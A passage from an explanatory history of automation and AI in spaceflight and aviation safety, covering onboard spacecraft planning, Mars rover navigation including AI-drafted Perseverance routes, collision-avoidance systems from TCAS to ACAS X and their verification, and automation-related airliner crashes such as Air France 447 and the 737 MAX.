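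Model checking deals with this kind of error directly by exploring every possible order of steps in a simplified version of the program, rather than relying on repeated runs to hit the order that fails. In 1997 Havelund and colleagues had tried it on part of the executive. They took about 12 person-weeks to reduce some 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model, which the checker could search in 20 seconds or less. It found four concurrency errors and a minor inefficiency. One of the errors had the same pattern as the later deadlock, a gap between a check and the sleep that followed it, and they recommended fixing it with a critical section.

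The warning did not prevent the failure, because programmers wrote the faulty code after the study ended. The study was meant to evaluate model checking, and nobody had the job of applying it to the whole executive.

After the deadlock, the same group at Ames set itself a challenge. Some members, knowing only that the fault involved communication between the planner and the executive, picked out about 700 suspicious lines of code and gave them to colleagues, who built a model over the weekend. The checker found the deadlock. The result was impressive, but several people had already recognised the pattern from 1997, so the check mostly confirmed a suspicion. A hand-made model can also leave out the detail that causes a bug. Still, a method that covers every order of events suits this problem far better than more test runs. Researchers have since adapted formal proof to neural networks, including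 some for collision avoidance.

### Earth Observing-1

Remote Agent ran for only a few days, which was too short to show whether planning software would be worth using routinely. The Autonomous Sciencecraft software on Earth Observing-1, a NASA imaging satellite, provides much better evidence. JPL's software began making decisions on board in January 2004, after the satellite had met its original goals, so the mission had less to lose. Signals reached the satellite in Earth orbit with almost no delay, but ground contacts were normally about three hours apart, and people needed time to examine an image before requesting another.

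*Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report* describes the cycle, using Mount Etna as an example. The satellite photographs the volcano, and software counts the hot pixels in the infrared image and compares the total with an earlier count. If the software finds new lava, the satellite sends the image to Earth and can schedule another look. If not, the software can discard the image and have the planner add another target. The planner was AI, but most of the image analysis used simple thresholds that scientists had set, with no machine learning.

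The engineers ran the software on the data recorder's processor, separate from the main flight computer. The planner produced plans within the spacecraft's limits, the executive checked commands again before sending them, and the original flight software kept its own fault protection. In practice, however, spacecraft data sometimes reached the executive too slowly, so the engineers left out its checks for several time-critical commands.

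By July 2005 the team had recorded about 25 anomalies and had lost images in four of them. The most common cause was a mistake in the model of the spacecraft. In flight, for instance, the instruments received commands several seconds late, a serious delay when an image took only eight seconds. The ground testbed had no real instruments, so tests on it had not revealed the delay. The engineers changed the model so that commands went out earlier.

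Sherwood, Chien and colleagues (2006), in *Enhancing Science and Automating Operations using Onboard Autonomy*, report that the satellite acquired more than 4,000 further images autonomously after the validation tests. In over 400 cases, the software analysed data and triggered another observation by itself. They also claim a hundredfold increase in scientific return, which they measure as events captured per megabyte sent to Earth. This measure can overstate the benefit, because deleting dull images improves it even if the satellite captures no more events.

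The satellite's annual operating costs fell from $3.6 million to $1.6 million, and the team attributed about half of the reduction to the software. NASA says flight engineers previously needed 67 steps to acquire an image. The satellite eventually ran short of fuel, and NASA scheduled its shutdown for 30 March 2017.

### Rovers that choose rocks and paths

On Mars, similar software helps rovers use time they would otherwise spend waiting. After a drive, scientists can't choose a rock to study until they have seen where the rover stopped. A program called AEGIS finds rocks in the rover's images and ranks them by criteria scientists set. A poor choice wastes an observation but does not endanger the rover. NASA first used AEGIS on Opportunity and later on Curiosity and Perseverance. Raymond Francis and colleagues reported in 2017 that on Curiosity it picked the kind of material scientists wanted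 93% of the time, compared with an expected 24% for pointing the instrument blindly.

Driving can endanger a rover. In 2009, Spirit became stuck in soft sand and never got out. Human planners therefore study the ground ahead and set waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. Between waypoints, Perseverance can steer itself with AutoNav, which maps the terrain from camera images and compares possible paths, a form of AI called planning by search. Vandi Verma and colleagues reported in 2023 that AutoNav had evaluated the ground for 88% of the 17.7 kilometres Perseverance drove in its first Martian year. Opportunity drove only 2.4 kilometres this way in its entire mission. People still supplied Perseverance's waypoints, so the rover did not choose 88% of its route unaided.

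### The drives of December 2025

JPL's engineers used Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, to draft the waypoints for two of Perseverance's drives on the rim of Jezero Crater. The rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) calls these the first AI-planned drives on another world. The description is accurate for the waypoints, but AutoNav had been planning the shorter stretches between them for years.

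The models worked on Earth before the team sent any commands. They received high-resolution images from an orbiting camera and data on the slope of the ground, identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous path. Anthropic, which developed Claude, describes the process in *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. The engineers first supplied data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude then built the path from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its own draft, and wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a format JPL had created for earlier rovers.

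The two organisations' accounts agree on the outline but differ on points that matter for judging the result:

| | JPL | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Images | The same imagery and data that human planners use | Overhead images, none from ground level |
| Human changes | Mentions none, and says human route planners had no input | Minor changes by the engineers |
| Simulation of over 500,000 variables | Checked that the commands suited the flight software | Checked the rover's expected positions and looked for hazards |
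| Planning time | No figure | Engineers estimate a saving of half |

Anthropic's account of the editing is more specific, and it is easier to believe because it is less flattering to the company's own product. Ground-level images showed the engineers the sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor more clearly, so they divided the route there into shorter segments. The edit may have been small, but sand had trapped the Spirit rover. A simulation could not be relied on to catch such a problem because it can only test a route against the terrain data it has.

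Perseverance also kept some control over its path. JPL's animation of the second drive shows the rover evaluating several possible paths as it moved towards a waypoint. If a waypoint had led towards a rock too small to see from orbit, AutoNav might have steered the rover around it. The drives therefore tested a sequence of model, engineers, simulator and rover, in which each stage after the first could correct some of the previous stage's mistakes.

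The drives show that a general-purpose model can draft a usable route in the rover's own command format, and that a flight team can fit the draft into its normal checks. They provide very little evidence of reliability, because if each drive had the same chance of failure, two successes would rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 78%. To judge the model by itself, JPL would need to compare many of the model's unedited routes with human routes over the same ground and count the dangerous mistakes in each. Testing the claim that the model saves time would require a similar comparison, including the hours engineers spend preparing the model's data and checking its work.

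## Collision avoidance that instructs or overrides pilots, 1981 to 2026

JPL's engineers had time to check a route for Perseverance before the rover moved, but pilots on a collision course need an instruction they can follow at once. Two airliners flying head-on at 450 knots each get a nautical mile closer every four seconds. In 1981 the FAA decided to develop the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) to give pilots such instructions. Congress made it compulsory on large airliners after a DC-9 and a small Piper collided over Cerritos, California, in 1986, killing 82 people.

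TCAS II, the version that gives pilots instructions, follows fixed rules, so it is conventional automation. Its intended successor, ACAS X, gets its behaviour from an optimisation, which makes it AI in the broad sense. Engineers have also tried storing ACAS X's decisions in neural networks, a form of machine learning.

### How TCAS II picks a manoeuvre

TCAS transmits a radio interrogation about once a second, and the transponders of nearby aircraft reply. It estimates each aircraft's distance, bearing and height from the timing, direction and content of the reply (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, 2012). It then divides the distance by the closing speed to get the time to closest approach, which is 36 seconds for two aircraft nine nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots.

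When that time falls to between 20 and 48 seconds, depending mainly on altitude, the crew hear "Traffic, traffic". According to the FAA, this traffic advisory helps them look for the other aircraft and prepare, but they must not manoeuvre in response to it. A resolution advisory, which tells them to change or limit their climb or descent, follows at between 15 and 35 seconds. TCAS also alerts when the distance falls below a set minimum, because time alone is a poor test for aircraft that converge slowly. Two aircraft a third of a mile apart and closing at 20 knots have a minute left, but a slight turn could remove most of it.

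To choose a direction, TCAS predicts what would happen if the pilot waited five seconds and then began a standard climb or descent. It aims for a vertical gap of 300 to 700 feet. According to the FAA, if both directions would achieve that gap, TCAS chooses the one that does not take the aircraft through the other's altitude. It then selects the gentlest rate that achieves the gap. TCAS II never advises a turn, partly because it measures bearing too crudely.

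If both aircraft have TCAS II, the two units exchange messages so that one crew climbs while the other descends. If both units choose the same direction at the same moment, the one on the aircraft with the higher identification number must reverse its choice. The air traffic controller takes no part in this exchange.

### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev 154 and a DHL Boeing 757 were flying on crossing paths at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* records that the Tupolev was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people aboard, and the Boeing from Bergamo to Brussels with two pilots. The Zurich controller handling both aircraft was working alone while his colleague rested, and was also guiding a late Airbus from a second workstation. Maintenance had disabled his main telephone lines and part of his conflict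 warning system.

| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory |
| 43 | The controller tells the crew to descend | |
| 36 | TCAS: "Climb, climb" | TCAS: "Descend, descend" |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction | |
| 22 | | TCAS: "Increase descent" |
| 13 | | The crew report a "TCAS descent" |
| 8 | TCAS: "Increase climb" | |

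The Tupolev's pilots had already begun to descend when TCAS issued an advisory to climb. One of them pointed out the contradiction, and another answered that the controller was guiding them down. The Boeing's crew followed their own advisory to descend, and the two aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing everyone aboard both.

The Tupolev crew had some reason to trust the controller, because their operating manual described his instructions and their own lookout as the main protection against a collision, and TCAS as an addition. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the German investigators found the international rules for responding to an advisory ambiguous. The Aviation Safety Network quotes the investigators as calling the rules and manuals "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory". They also blamed Zurich's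 air traffic service for tolerating single-controller night shifts for years.

The problem had also arisen in January 2001, when a Japan Airlines crew followed a controller's instruction to descend although TCAS told them to climb, and narrowly missed another of the airline's jets. After Überlingen, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) made explicit that, from November 2003, pilots had to follow a resolution advisory even against a controller's instruction, and were never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once a crew reports an advisory, the controller must stop directing that aircraft until the conflict is over. The rule depends mainly on pilots obeying the advisory, because the report can come too late. At Überlingen, the Boeing's crew reported their advisory 23 seconds after receiving it.

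The software also had a weakness. TCAS could reverse an advisory when the other aircraft did something unexpected, but *TCAS II version 7.1* describes cases in which the earlier version 7.0 failed to do so because the two aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other vertically. This happens when one crew follows TCAS and the other descends alongside them. Kochenderfer and colleagues believe a reversal telling the Boeing to climb would have prevented the collision.

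European specialists proposed a correction in 2004. Lincoln Laboratory (2018), a research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes testing it with the FAA in simulations designed to make the logic fail. Version 7.1 included the improved reversals. It also changed the instruction "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" to "Level off, level off". After hearing the old instruction, many pilots had climbed or descended faster when they should have slowed. European rules did not require the new version on every affected aircraft until December 2015, more than 13 years after the accident.

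Pilots in the United States still have some discretion. FAA guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation warns that a crew that does not respond to an advisory takes responsibility for separation. Some newer Airbus aircraft reduce the chance of a slow or mistaken response by letting the autopilot fly the advisory.

### ACAS X and the decision to wait

Another weakness of TCAS is that most of its resolution advisories concern aircraft in no danger. In several years of American data, 51% of advisories came from encounters in which pilots were deliberately passing 500 feet above or below traffic they could see. TCAS extends each aircraft's current path in a straight line, so it cannot allow for a climbing aircraft that is about to level off. Engineers added many special rules for such cases, and each one could affect the others.

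Lincoln Laboratory's developers replaced the rules with a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of a series of choices with uncertain results. It has four parts:

- The states describe the situation, including the height difference, the climb rates, the time left and any advisory already in force. ACAS X may need as many as 10 million.
- The actions are the possible advisories, together with giving none.
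- The probabilities state how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. They allow for pilots who respond late and for other aircraft that change course.
- The costs are large for a near collision and small for an advisory, with extra charges for strengthening or reversing one.

The expected cost of a state *s*, if the system makes the best choice *a* now and at every later step, is

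J(s) = min over a of [c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × J(s′)]

where *c* is the immediate cost and *P* is the probability of moving to the next state, *s′*. The computer starts from the moment of possible collision, where it knows the costs, and works backwards one step at a time. This method, called dynamic programming, takes every possible sequence of events into account without listing them all.

Suppose another aircraft is climbing towards yours and may level off below it. In this example, the penalties are invented: 1,000 for a near collision and 10 for an advisory.

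| Situation | Expected cost of an advisory | Expected cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds left, still climbing | 10 + 0.02 × 1,000 = 30 | 0.3 × 1,000 = 300 | Advise |
| 15 seconds left, levelling off | 10 | 0.002 × 1,000 = 2 | Wait |
| 25 seconds left, 30% chance it will keep climbing | 10 + 0.005 × 1,000 = 15 | 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 2 = 10.4 | Wait |

The third row uses the best results from the first two, because a system that waits at 25 seconds can still issue an advisory at 15. Waiting has the lower cost if the chance that the aircraft keeps climbing is below about 46%. If slow pilot responses made the late advisory fail 6% of the time instead of 2%, the cost of that advisory would rise to 70 and the cost of waiting to 22.4, so the system should advise at once.

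The real calculation took about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produced a 300-megabyte table. In flight, the computer only has to look up the answers. Because its sensors are imperfect, it considers several possible states each second. For each action, it averages the penalties across those states, weighted by how likely each state is, and it chooses the action with the lowest average.

In simulations, ACAS X issued 40% fewer advisories than TCAS. It issued 56% fewer in encounters with a planned gap of 500 feet and 78% fewer in those with a planned gap of 1,000 feet. The risk of a near collision was 4.8% of the risk without any system, compared with 9.0% for TCAS, a reduction of about 46%. The developers' article also gives an improvement of 54%, but that appears to be the share of TCAS's risk that remained. On approaches to parallel runways, however, ACAS X issued over a third more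 advisories than TCAS, because the developers had not included such approaches in the model it was optimised on.

Later studies report a different balance between safety and alerts. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) cites FAA work in which ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, improved safety by 20% and cut alerts by 65%. The developers may have given up some safety benefit for fewer interruptions when they tuned the optimisation's penalties, although the two studies may also have used different encounters. The NTSB calls ACAS X "machine learning-based", but Kochenderfer and colleagues describe an optimisation against probability models, some built from radar data.

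A table is easy to update but hard to inspect, because nobody can trace any of its millions of entries to a written requirement. One answer is to prove separately which advice is safe. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues derived geometric conditions under which an advisory is guaranteed to keep two aircraft apart, then found cases in which an early version of ACAS X gave advice that did not meet them. The proof depends on its assumptions about how the aircraft move. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) objected that earlier analyses had severely restricted the intruder's manoeuvres, and treated the encounter as a game in which the intruder has more freedom.

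### Neural networks in place of the table

ACAS Xu, the version for drones, can also command turns, so its lookup table has to cover the aircraft's relative direction and speed. An early version of the table took up more than two gigabytes. In 2016 Kyle Julian and colleagues trained neural networks to reproduce the table's values, with heavier penalties for errors that would change the preferred advisory. The networks needed about a thousandth of the storage and performed much like the table in simulation. But a network calculates an answer for any input, so engineers can't list all its answers as they can a table's entries, and some could be wrong for inputs that no test has tried.

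Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford addressed this in 2017 with a program called Reluplex. The drone's software consisted of 45 networks, each with 300 hidden units that added up their weighted inputs and replaced any negative total with zero. Each unit can be on or off, which gives up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to check one by one. Within a single combination, though, the network is a set of linear equations, so researchers can use algebra to check all the inputs that produce that combination at once.

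Reluplex starts from a property the network should have, such as advising a sharp right turn whenever an intruder is close and approaching from the left. It then searches for an input that breaks the property. It puts off deciding whether a unit is on or off for as long as possible, and splits the problem into two cases only when it must. Often no split is needed. For example, if the inputs under study can only make a unit's total negative, that unit is always off. If no input can break the property, the property is proved for all the inputs under study, including untested ones.

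Katz and colleagues proved several properties this way. One check ran out of time, and another found an input for which the network gave the wrong kind of advice. They also showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so the time needed can grow very rapidly with the size of the network.

A drone can still collide after its network has been proved to give the right advice in one situation, because each turn changes the situation for the next advisory. In 2022, Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran examined whole sequences of advisories. They assumed perfect sensors, an instant response and an intruder that flew straight, all of which favoured the system, and still found encounters in which the early networks led to a collision. Those networks were research prototypes, so the result is not evidence against the ACAS Xu standard that RTCA published in 2020, which uses tables instead of networks.

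Verification has since become much faster. In an annual competition that began in 2020, newer programs usually resolve the original ACAS Xu questions in seconds. They can also handle far larger networks, though mostly to prove that small changes to a given input will not alter the network's output. As of 2026, proofs about complete encounters still depend on simplified models of aircraft and sensors. In 2021, Mathieu Damour and colleagues suggested a compromise in which the drone would use the network only in regions where engineers had proved its advice acceptable, and the original table elsewhere. This saves less memory than replacing the table entirely, but the safety case no longer depends on the network being correct everywhere in its operational design domain.

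### Auto GCAS

A collision advisory is useless to a pilot who is unconscious. Fighter pilots can pass out in hard turns, and they also fly into the ground when they become disoriented or concentrate too long on a target. In 2014 the US Air Force began to equip its F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes control briefly and flies the aircraft away from the ground. Lockheed Martin, the Air Force and NASA had developed it over several decades. It is conventional automation and works in a continuous cycle:

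1. The navigation system locates the aircraft on a stored digital map of the terrain.
2. The computer picks out the highest ground near the aircraft's path.
3. It predicts the path of a recovery begun at that moment, in which the aircraft rolls its wings level and pulls up at about 5 g.
4. If the predicted path, with a margin for error, touches the terrain, the autopilot flies the recovery.
5. It returns control to the pilot when the aircraft is clear.

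The pilot can cancel an Auto GCAS recovery with a switch on the control stick, whereas the crew at Nagoya were conscious but did not know how to stop the autopilot from opposing their control inputs.

The designers set three rules, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. A recovery triggered by bad data could cause a crash, so the system does not act when its sensor data is unreliable, even if the ground may be close. It acts late because of the second rule. Fighter pilots train at low level and dive at targets, and they would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. A jet diving steeply at 500 knots loses more than 800 feet a second, so acting even two seconds early would rule out much of this flying. The designers therefore aimed to activate the system only after an alert pilot would have pulled up.

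In 2016 a student F-16 pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g, and the aircraft went into a steep dive. While his instructor radioed him to recover, Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft level and pulled it up. Lockheed Martin credited the system in 2019 with saving eight pilots in seven incidents, and later counts put the total at about a dozen aircraft. Investigators can be fairly sure of such cases because the flight recorder shows where the aircraft was heading. But the totals come from the system's developers and operators and leave out crashes it failed to prevent, so they don't give a success rate.

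Nhut Ho and colleagues interviewed F-16 pilots during the system's first year of service about whether they trusted it. Most did, though with some scepticism. Reports of saved lives increased their trust, and the pilots tended to blame faults on hardware, not on the system's logic. They did not think an activation would damage a pilot's reputation, which the researchers had not expected.

Symbols on the pilot's display move toward each other as an activation approaches, and the researchers thought this cue might change how pilots flew. A pilot who can see how much room is left may be tempted to use it. Interviews can't show whether this happens, or whether pilots trust the system more than they should. They do support the decision to rank not impeding the pilot above avoiding a collision, because the system can't prevent collisions if pilots switch it off.

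### Washington, 2025

TCAS also withholds its resolution advisories near the ground, to avoid interrupting pilots at awkward moments. On 29 January 2025, a PSA Airlines CRJ700 regional jet was about to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington when it collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River. All 67 people on the two aircraft died.

The controller had warned the helicopter crew about the jet. They twice reported traffic in sight and took responsibility for avoiding it visually, but the NTSB concluded that they were unaware of the coming collision. When the controller told them to pass behind the jet, a radio transmission from their own cockpit blocked most of his words.

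The jet's crew heard "Traffic, traffic" 19 seconds before impact, at about 450 feet. The call did not include the helicopter's position, and the airline had trained its pilots not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone. TCAS issues no resolution advisories below 900 feet during a descent, so the crew never received an instruction to climb. They saw the helicopter about one second before the collision.

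The designers of TCAS had chosen that limit partly because aircraft waiting on the ground used to set off advisories in landing aircraft. Newer transponders report whether an aircraft is on the ground, but nobody had adjusted the limit accordingly.

Lincoln Laboratory simulated the encounter with different equipment and limits, running each case at least 100 times with varied sensor errors:

| Change | Result |
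|---|---|
| ACAS Xa on the jet, with its present limits | Traffic advisory about 8 seconds earlier, but no resolution advisory |
| TCAS on the jet, with advisories down to 300 feet | Near-collision risk more than 65% lower |
| ACAS Xa on the jet, with advisories down to 300 feet | Near-collision risk more than 90% lower |
| ACAS Xr, a draft helicopter version, on the Black Hawk | Near-collision risk more than 50% lower |

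Lowering the limit would therefore have protected the jet more than installing the new system unchanged. The simulated pilots always obeyed a resolution advisory within five seconds, which a busy crew might not manage at 400 feet. The simulations also measured the benefit in only one encounter and did not estimate how many safe landings the lower limit would interrupt. So the NTSB asked the FAA to study the limits first and require the change only if it proves safe. It also recommended ACAS X for new and existing airliners.

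The control tower's equipment, in contrast, alerted too often. A conflict alert began 26 seconds before the collision, and the controller questioned the helicopter crew six seconds later, after finishing another exchange. In the previous half hour, the same alarm had sounded in the background of 18 of his transmissions. The NTSB cites an estimate that 81 to 87% of such alerts are unnecessary, and warns that controllers may stop responding to them properly. Its report cannot show that frequent alerts slowed the controller that night. FLYING's *NTSB Issues Recommendations After Fatal D.C. Collision* reports that the probable cause was the FAA's placement of a helicopter route close to a runway approach, along with too much reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other.

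RTCA finished the standard for ACAS Xa, a better system than TCAS, in 2018, but no airliner was using the new system by January 2026. European regulators did not accept it until March 2025, and no rule requires airlines to replace TCAS with it.

Congress has concentrated on a different technology, ADS-B In. Aircraft in busy American airspace must already broadcast their position, and ADS-B In lets pilots receive these broadcasts and see nearby traffic on a display. In the NTSB's simulation, such a system would have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision and shown them where to look. ADS-B In would give pilots earlier warning but would not instruct them to climb or descend. On 17 November 2026, lawmakers announced an agreement to require it on airliners and other civilian aircraft, according to KSL's *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*. *Lawmakers Reach Deal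 on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026) reports that they were still negotiating the military provisions, and neither chamber had yet passed the compromise. The NTSB noted that the House's earlier bill required only a study of whether lowering the altitude limits was feasible.

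## Automation accidents and the reforms they brought, 2009 to 2020

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) does nothing when its sensor data is unreliable. Airliners are harder to fly without their automation, which handles most of each trip. Bad sensor data contributed to three airliner crashes between 2009 and 2019. In one, an Airbus crashed after its autopilot disconnected. In the other two, Boeings crashed after their software repeatedly pushed the nose down. The systems involved were all conventional automation, not AI.

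### Air France 447

On the night of 31 May 2009, an Air France A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people aboard. Its flight controls used the same kinds of control laws as the A320's. About three and a half hours later, the captain went to rest, leaving two co-pilots at the controls. After the crash, the flight recorders lay on the Atlantic seabed for 23 months. The French accident investigation authority, the BEA, used them to reconstruct the flight in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

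The A330 measures its airspeed with three pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. Having three protects against a fault in one, but at 35,000 feet ice crystals probably blocked them all at about the same time. The computers detected the inconsistent speeds and rejected them. The autopilot and autothrottle disconnected, and the flight controls switched from normal law to a form of alternate law that no longer prevented a stall.

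The crew needed to keep the wings roughly level and hold a suitable pitch and thrust until the airspeed readings returned, which took 29 seconds on the left display and about a minute on the right.

| Time since the autopilot disconnected | Events |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The co-pilot in the right seat takes the controls, corrects a roll and pulls the nose up |
| 0:11 | The other co-pilot says that they have lost the speeds, and soon asks him several times to descend |
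| 0:46 | The stall warning starts and sounds for 54 seconds. The flying pilot selects full thrust and keeps pulling, and the aircraft peaks at about 38,000 feet |
| 1:37 | The captain returns. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet per minute |
| 4:23 | The aircraft hits the sea, killing everyone aboard |

The climb, at up to 7,000 feet per minute, used up the aircraft's speed. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle, and pilots recover by lowering the nose. The engines and control surfaces worked throughout.

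The stall warning may have discouraged the pilot from lowering the nose, which was the right response. The computers treated the angle of attack as invalid whenever the measured speed was below 60 knots, which stopped the warning. When the pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, he seems to have reacted by pulling the nose back up, which silenced it.

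### What the pilots may have believed

Neither co-pilot mentioned a stall. The BEA inferred their thinking from their words and control movements, so its explanations are hypotheses. The co-pilot who was flying may have thought the aircraft was going too fast. He said he had the impression that they had speed, pulled the thrust back to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes. Buffeting, the shaking that comes with a stall, could have supported this belief because some training material also linked it to excessive speed.

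His main display may have misled him as well. The flight director, a pair of bars that show a pilot where to point the nose, had disappeared and come back in a different mode. Just before the long stall warning, the bars were indicating a climb of 1,400 feet per minute. An altitude alarm had been sounding for 34 of the previous 46 seconds. He may also have believed that this aircraft could not stall, which was true in normal law. The warning panel listed the loss of protections, but no message indicated that the computers had rejected the airspeeds.

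Neither co-pilot had trained in manual flying at high altitude, or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed at that height, so they had no such skill to lose. Bainbridge's warning that operators take over without practice, and at the worst moment, fits the case better than a simple loss of flying skill does.

Earlier crews with blocked probes had often failed to apply the procedure too, and some had dismissed the stall warning as false. Those crews had stayed close to their flight paths, so the airline, Airbus and the authorities considered the procedure an adequate safeguard. Engineers had classed the loss of airspeed data as a "major" failure because they assumed pilots would diagnose it quickly. The BEA concluded that the accident did not support the assumptions about pilot behaviour behind that classification.

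### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Boeing 777 with working sensors and engines struck a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 307 people aboard died. According to the NTSB, the pilot was too high and selected an autopilot mode to descend faster. Because the aircraft was below the altitude set on the panel, the autopilot began to climb instead. He disconnected it and pulled the thrust levers to idle. That put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD, in which it no longer controlled airspeed.

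The pilot thought the autothrottle was still controlling the speed, and the crew noticed the problem too late to climb away. Sarter and Woods had found this kind of mode confusion in simulators in the 1990s. The NTSB put the crew's handling and monitoring of the approach first among the causes. As quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, it also blamed the complexity of the automation and Boeing's inadequate description of it. The NTSB's *Operational Factors* slides add that Asiana's policy was to use automation as much as possible, and that the pilot was experienced but lacked critical flying skills.

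### How MCAS worked

Boeing designed the 737 MAX to compete with a re-engined A320. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020), the MAX was the twelfth derivative of the 737, and the FAA approved it in March 2017. Its engines were larger than those of the previous model and sat further forward. At a high angle of attack, the engine casings produced lift that helped push the nose up, so the pilot did not have to pull back on the control column as hard as the rules require.

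The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) corrected this by tilting the stabiliser to push the nose down, so that pilots had to pull harder as the aircraft neared a stall. The Air France pilots lacked this cue, because an A330 in alternate law can slow into a stall without any increase in the pull on the stick.

Boeing first intended MCAS for steep turns at high speed. It needed both a high angle of attack and a high load factor to operate, and could move the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees. In 2016, flight tests showed that the aircraft also needed help at low speed, where the tail is less effective. Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and removed the load-factor condition. A reading from a single angle-of-attack sensor could now activate MCAS, although the aircraft carried two. It then worked as follows:

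1. With the flaps up and the autopilot off, the sensor reported a high angle of attack.
2. MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down by up to 2.5 degrees, which took about nine seconds.
3. If the pilot pressed the electric trim switch, MCAS stopped and the stabiliser moved back for as long as the pilot held the switch.
4. Five seconds after the pilot let go, MCAS began again if the sensor still read high.

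Each new MCAS movement started from wherever the pilot had left the stabiliser, so a pilot who undid only half of each 2.5-degree movement would be 1.25 degrees further out of trim every time. On earlier 737s, pulling on the column stopped automatic nose-down trim, but it did not stop MCAS. Boeing had bypassed that cutout because a pilot in a steep turn would already be pulling. The crew's elevator inputs and the automatic stabiliser movements could therefore work against each other, as they had at Nagoya.

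### Four seconds

Boeing classified an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major". A "catastrophic" classification would have ruled out a design that could fail because of a single sensor. Boeing based the lower classification on the assumption that pilots would recognise the stabiliser movement, counter it with the column and trim switch, and cut off the electric trim if it continued.

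*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, says Boeing assumed pilots would respond to an unintended MCAS activation within four seconds. One of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and called the result catastrophic, but Boeing did not tell the FAA. In 2015, a Boeing engineer had also asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor.

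On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with a sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The bad reading activated the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and corrupted the displayed speed and altitude. The crew were working through these alerts when MCAS started. The captain countered it more than 20 times, then handed over to the co-pilot, who trimmed less. The aircraft dived into the sea.

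The crew did not know that MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of their manual with the FAA's agreement. On the aircraft's previous flight, the pilots had faced the same fault and landed safely after switching off the electric trim, with help from a third pilot in the cockpit.

The FAA then reminded all crews of the cutoff procedure. Its analysis predicted about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software, but the agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a change. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew met a similar failure and did switch off the electric trim. By then the aircraft was badly out of trim and flying very fast, with the engines still at take-off thrust. The force of the air made the manual trim wheel too hard to turn. The crew switched the electric trim back on, MCAS moved the stabiliser again, and the aircraft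 dived into the ground about six minutes after take-off.

Insurance Journal's *House Report Slams FAA, Boeing for ‘Horrific Culmination’ of Failures* (2020) reports that 189 people died in the Lion Air crash and 157 in the Ethiopian one. American and French investigators later objected that the Ethiopian inquiry had paid too little attention to how the crew managed thrust and speed. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't justify Boeing's assumption about how pilots would respond. The NTSB had found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests moved the stabiliser without the alerts that a failed sensor would also set off, so the test pilots faced an easier problem than either airline crew.

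MCAS was conventional software that followed a fixed rule, and as far as investigators could tell, it carried out that rule correctly in both accidents. The errors were in the requirements and in the assumptions about how the crew would behave, so more rigorous programming would not have helped. A learned controller with the same single sensor and power over the stabiliser could cause the same crash. Assumptions about the crew matter for AI too. Pai's minor grade for a missed No Entry sign, for instance, relies on an attentive pilot. Developers of learned systems will often want to claim that a person will catch certain errors, and they need to test those claims under realistic alarms and workload.

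### Hand-flying and thinking ahead

In September 2013, two months after the Asiana crash, a group of regulators, airlines, manufacturers and researchers, including Sarter and Woods, completed a study called "Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems". According to NBAA (2014), an American business-aviation association, the study drew on interviews and on data from accidents, incidents and normal operations worldwide. The data on normal operations, which accident research usually lacks, came from observers who sat in the cockpit on more than 9,000 flights.

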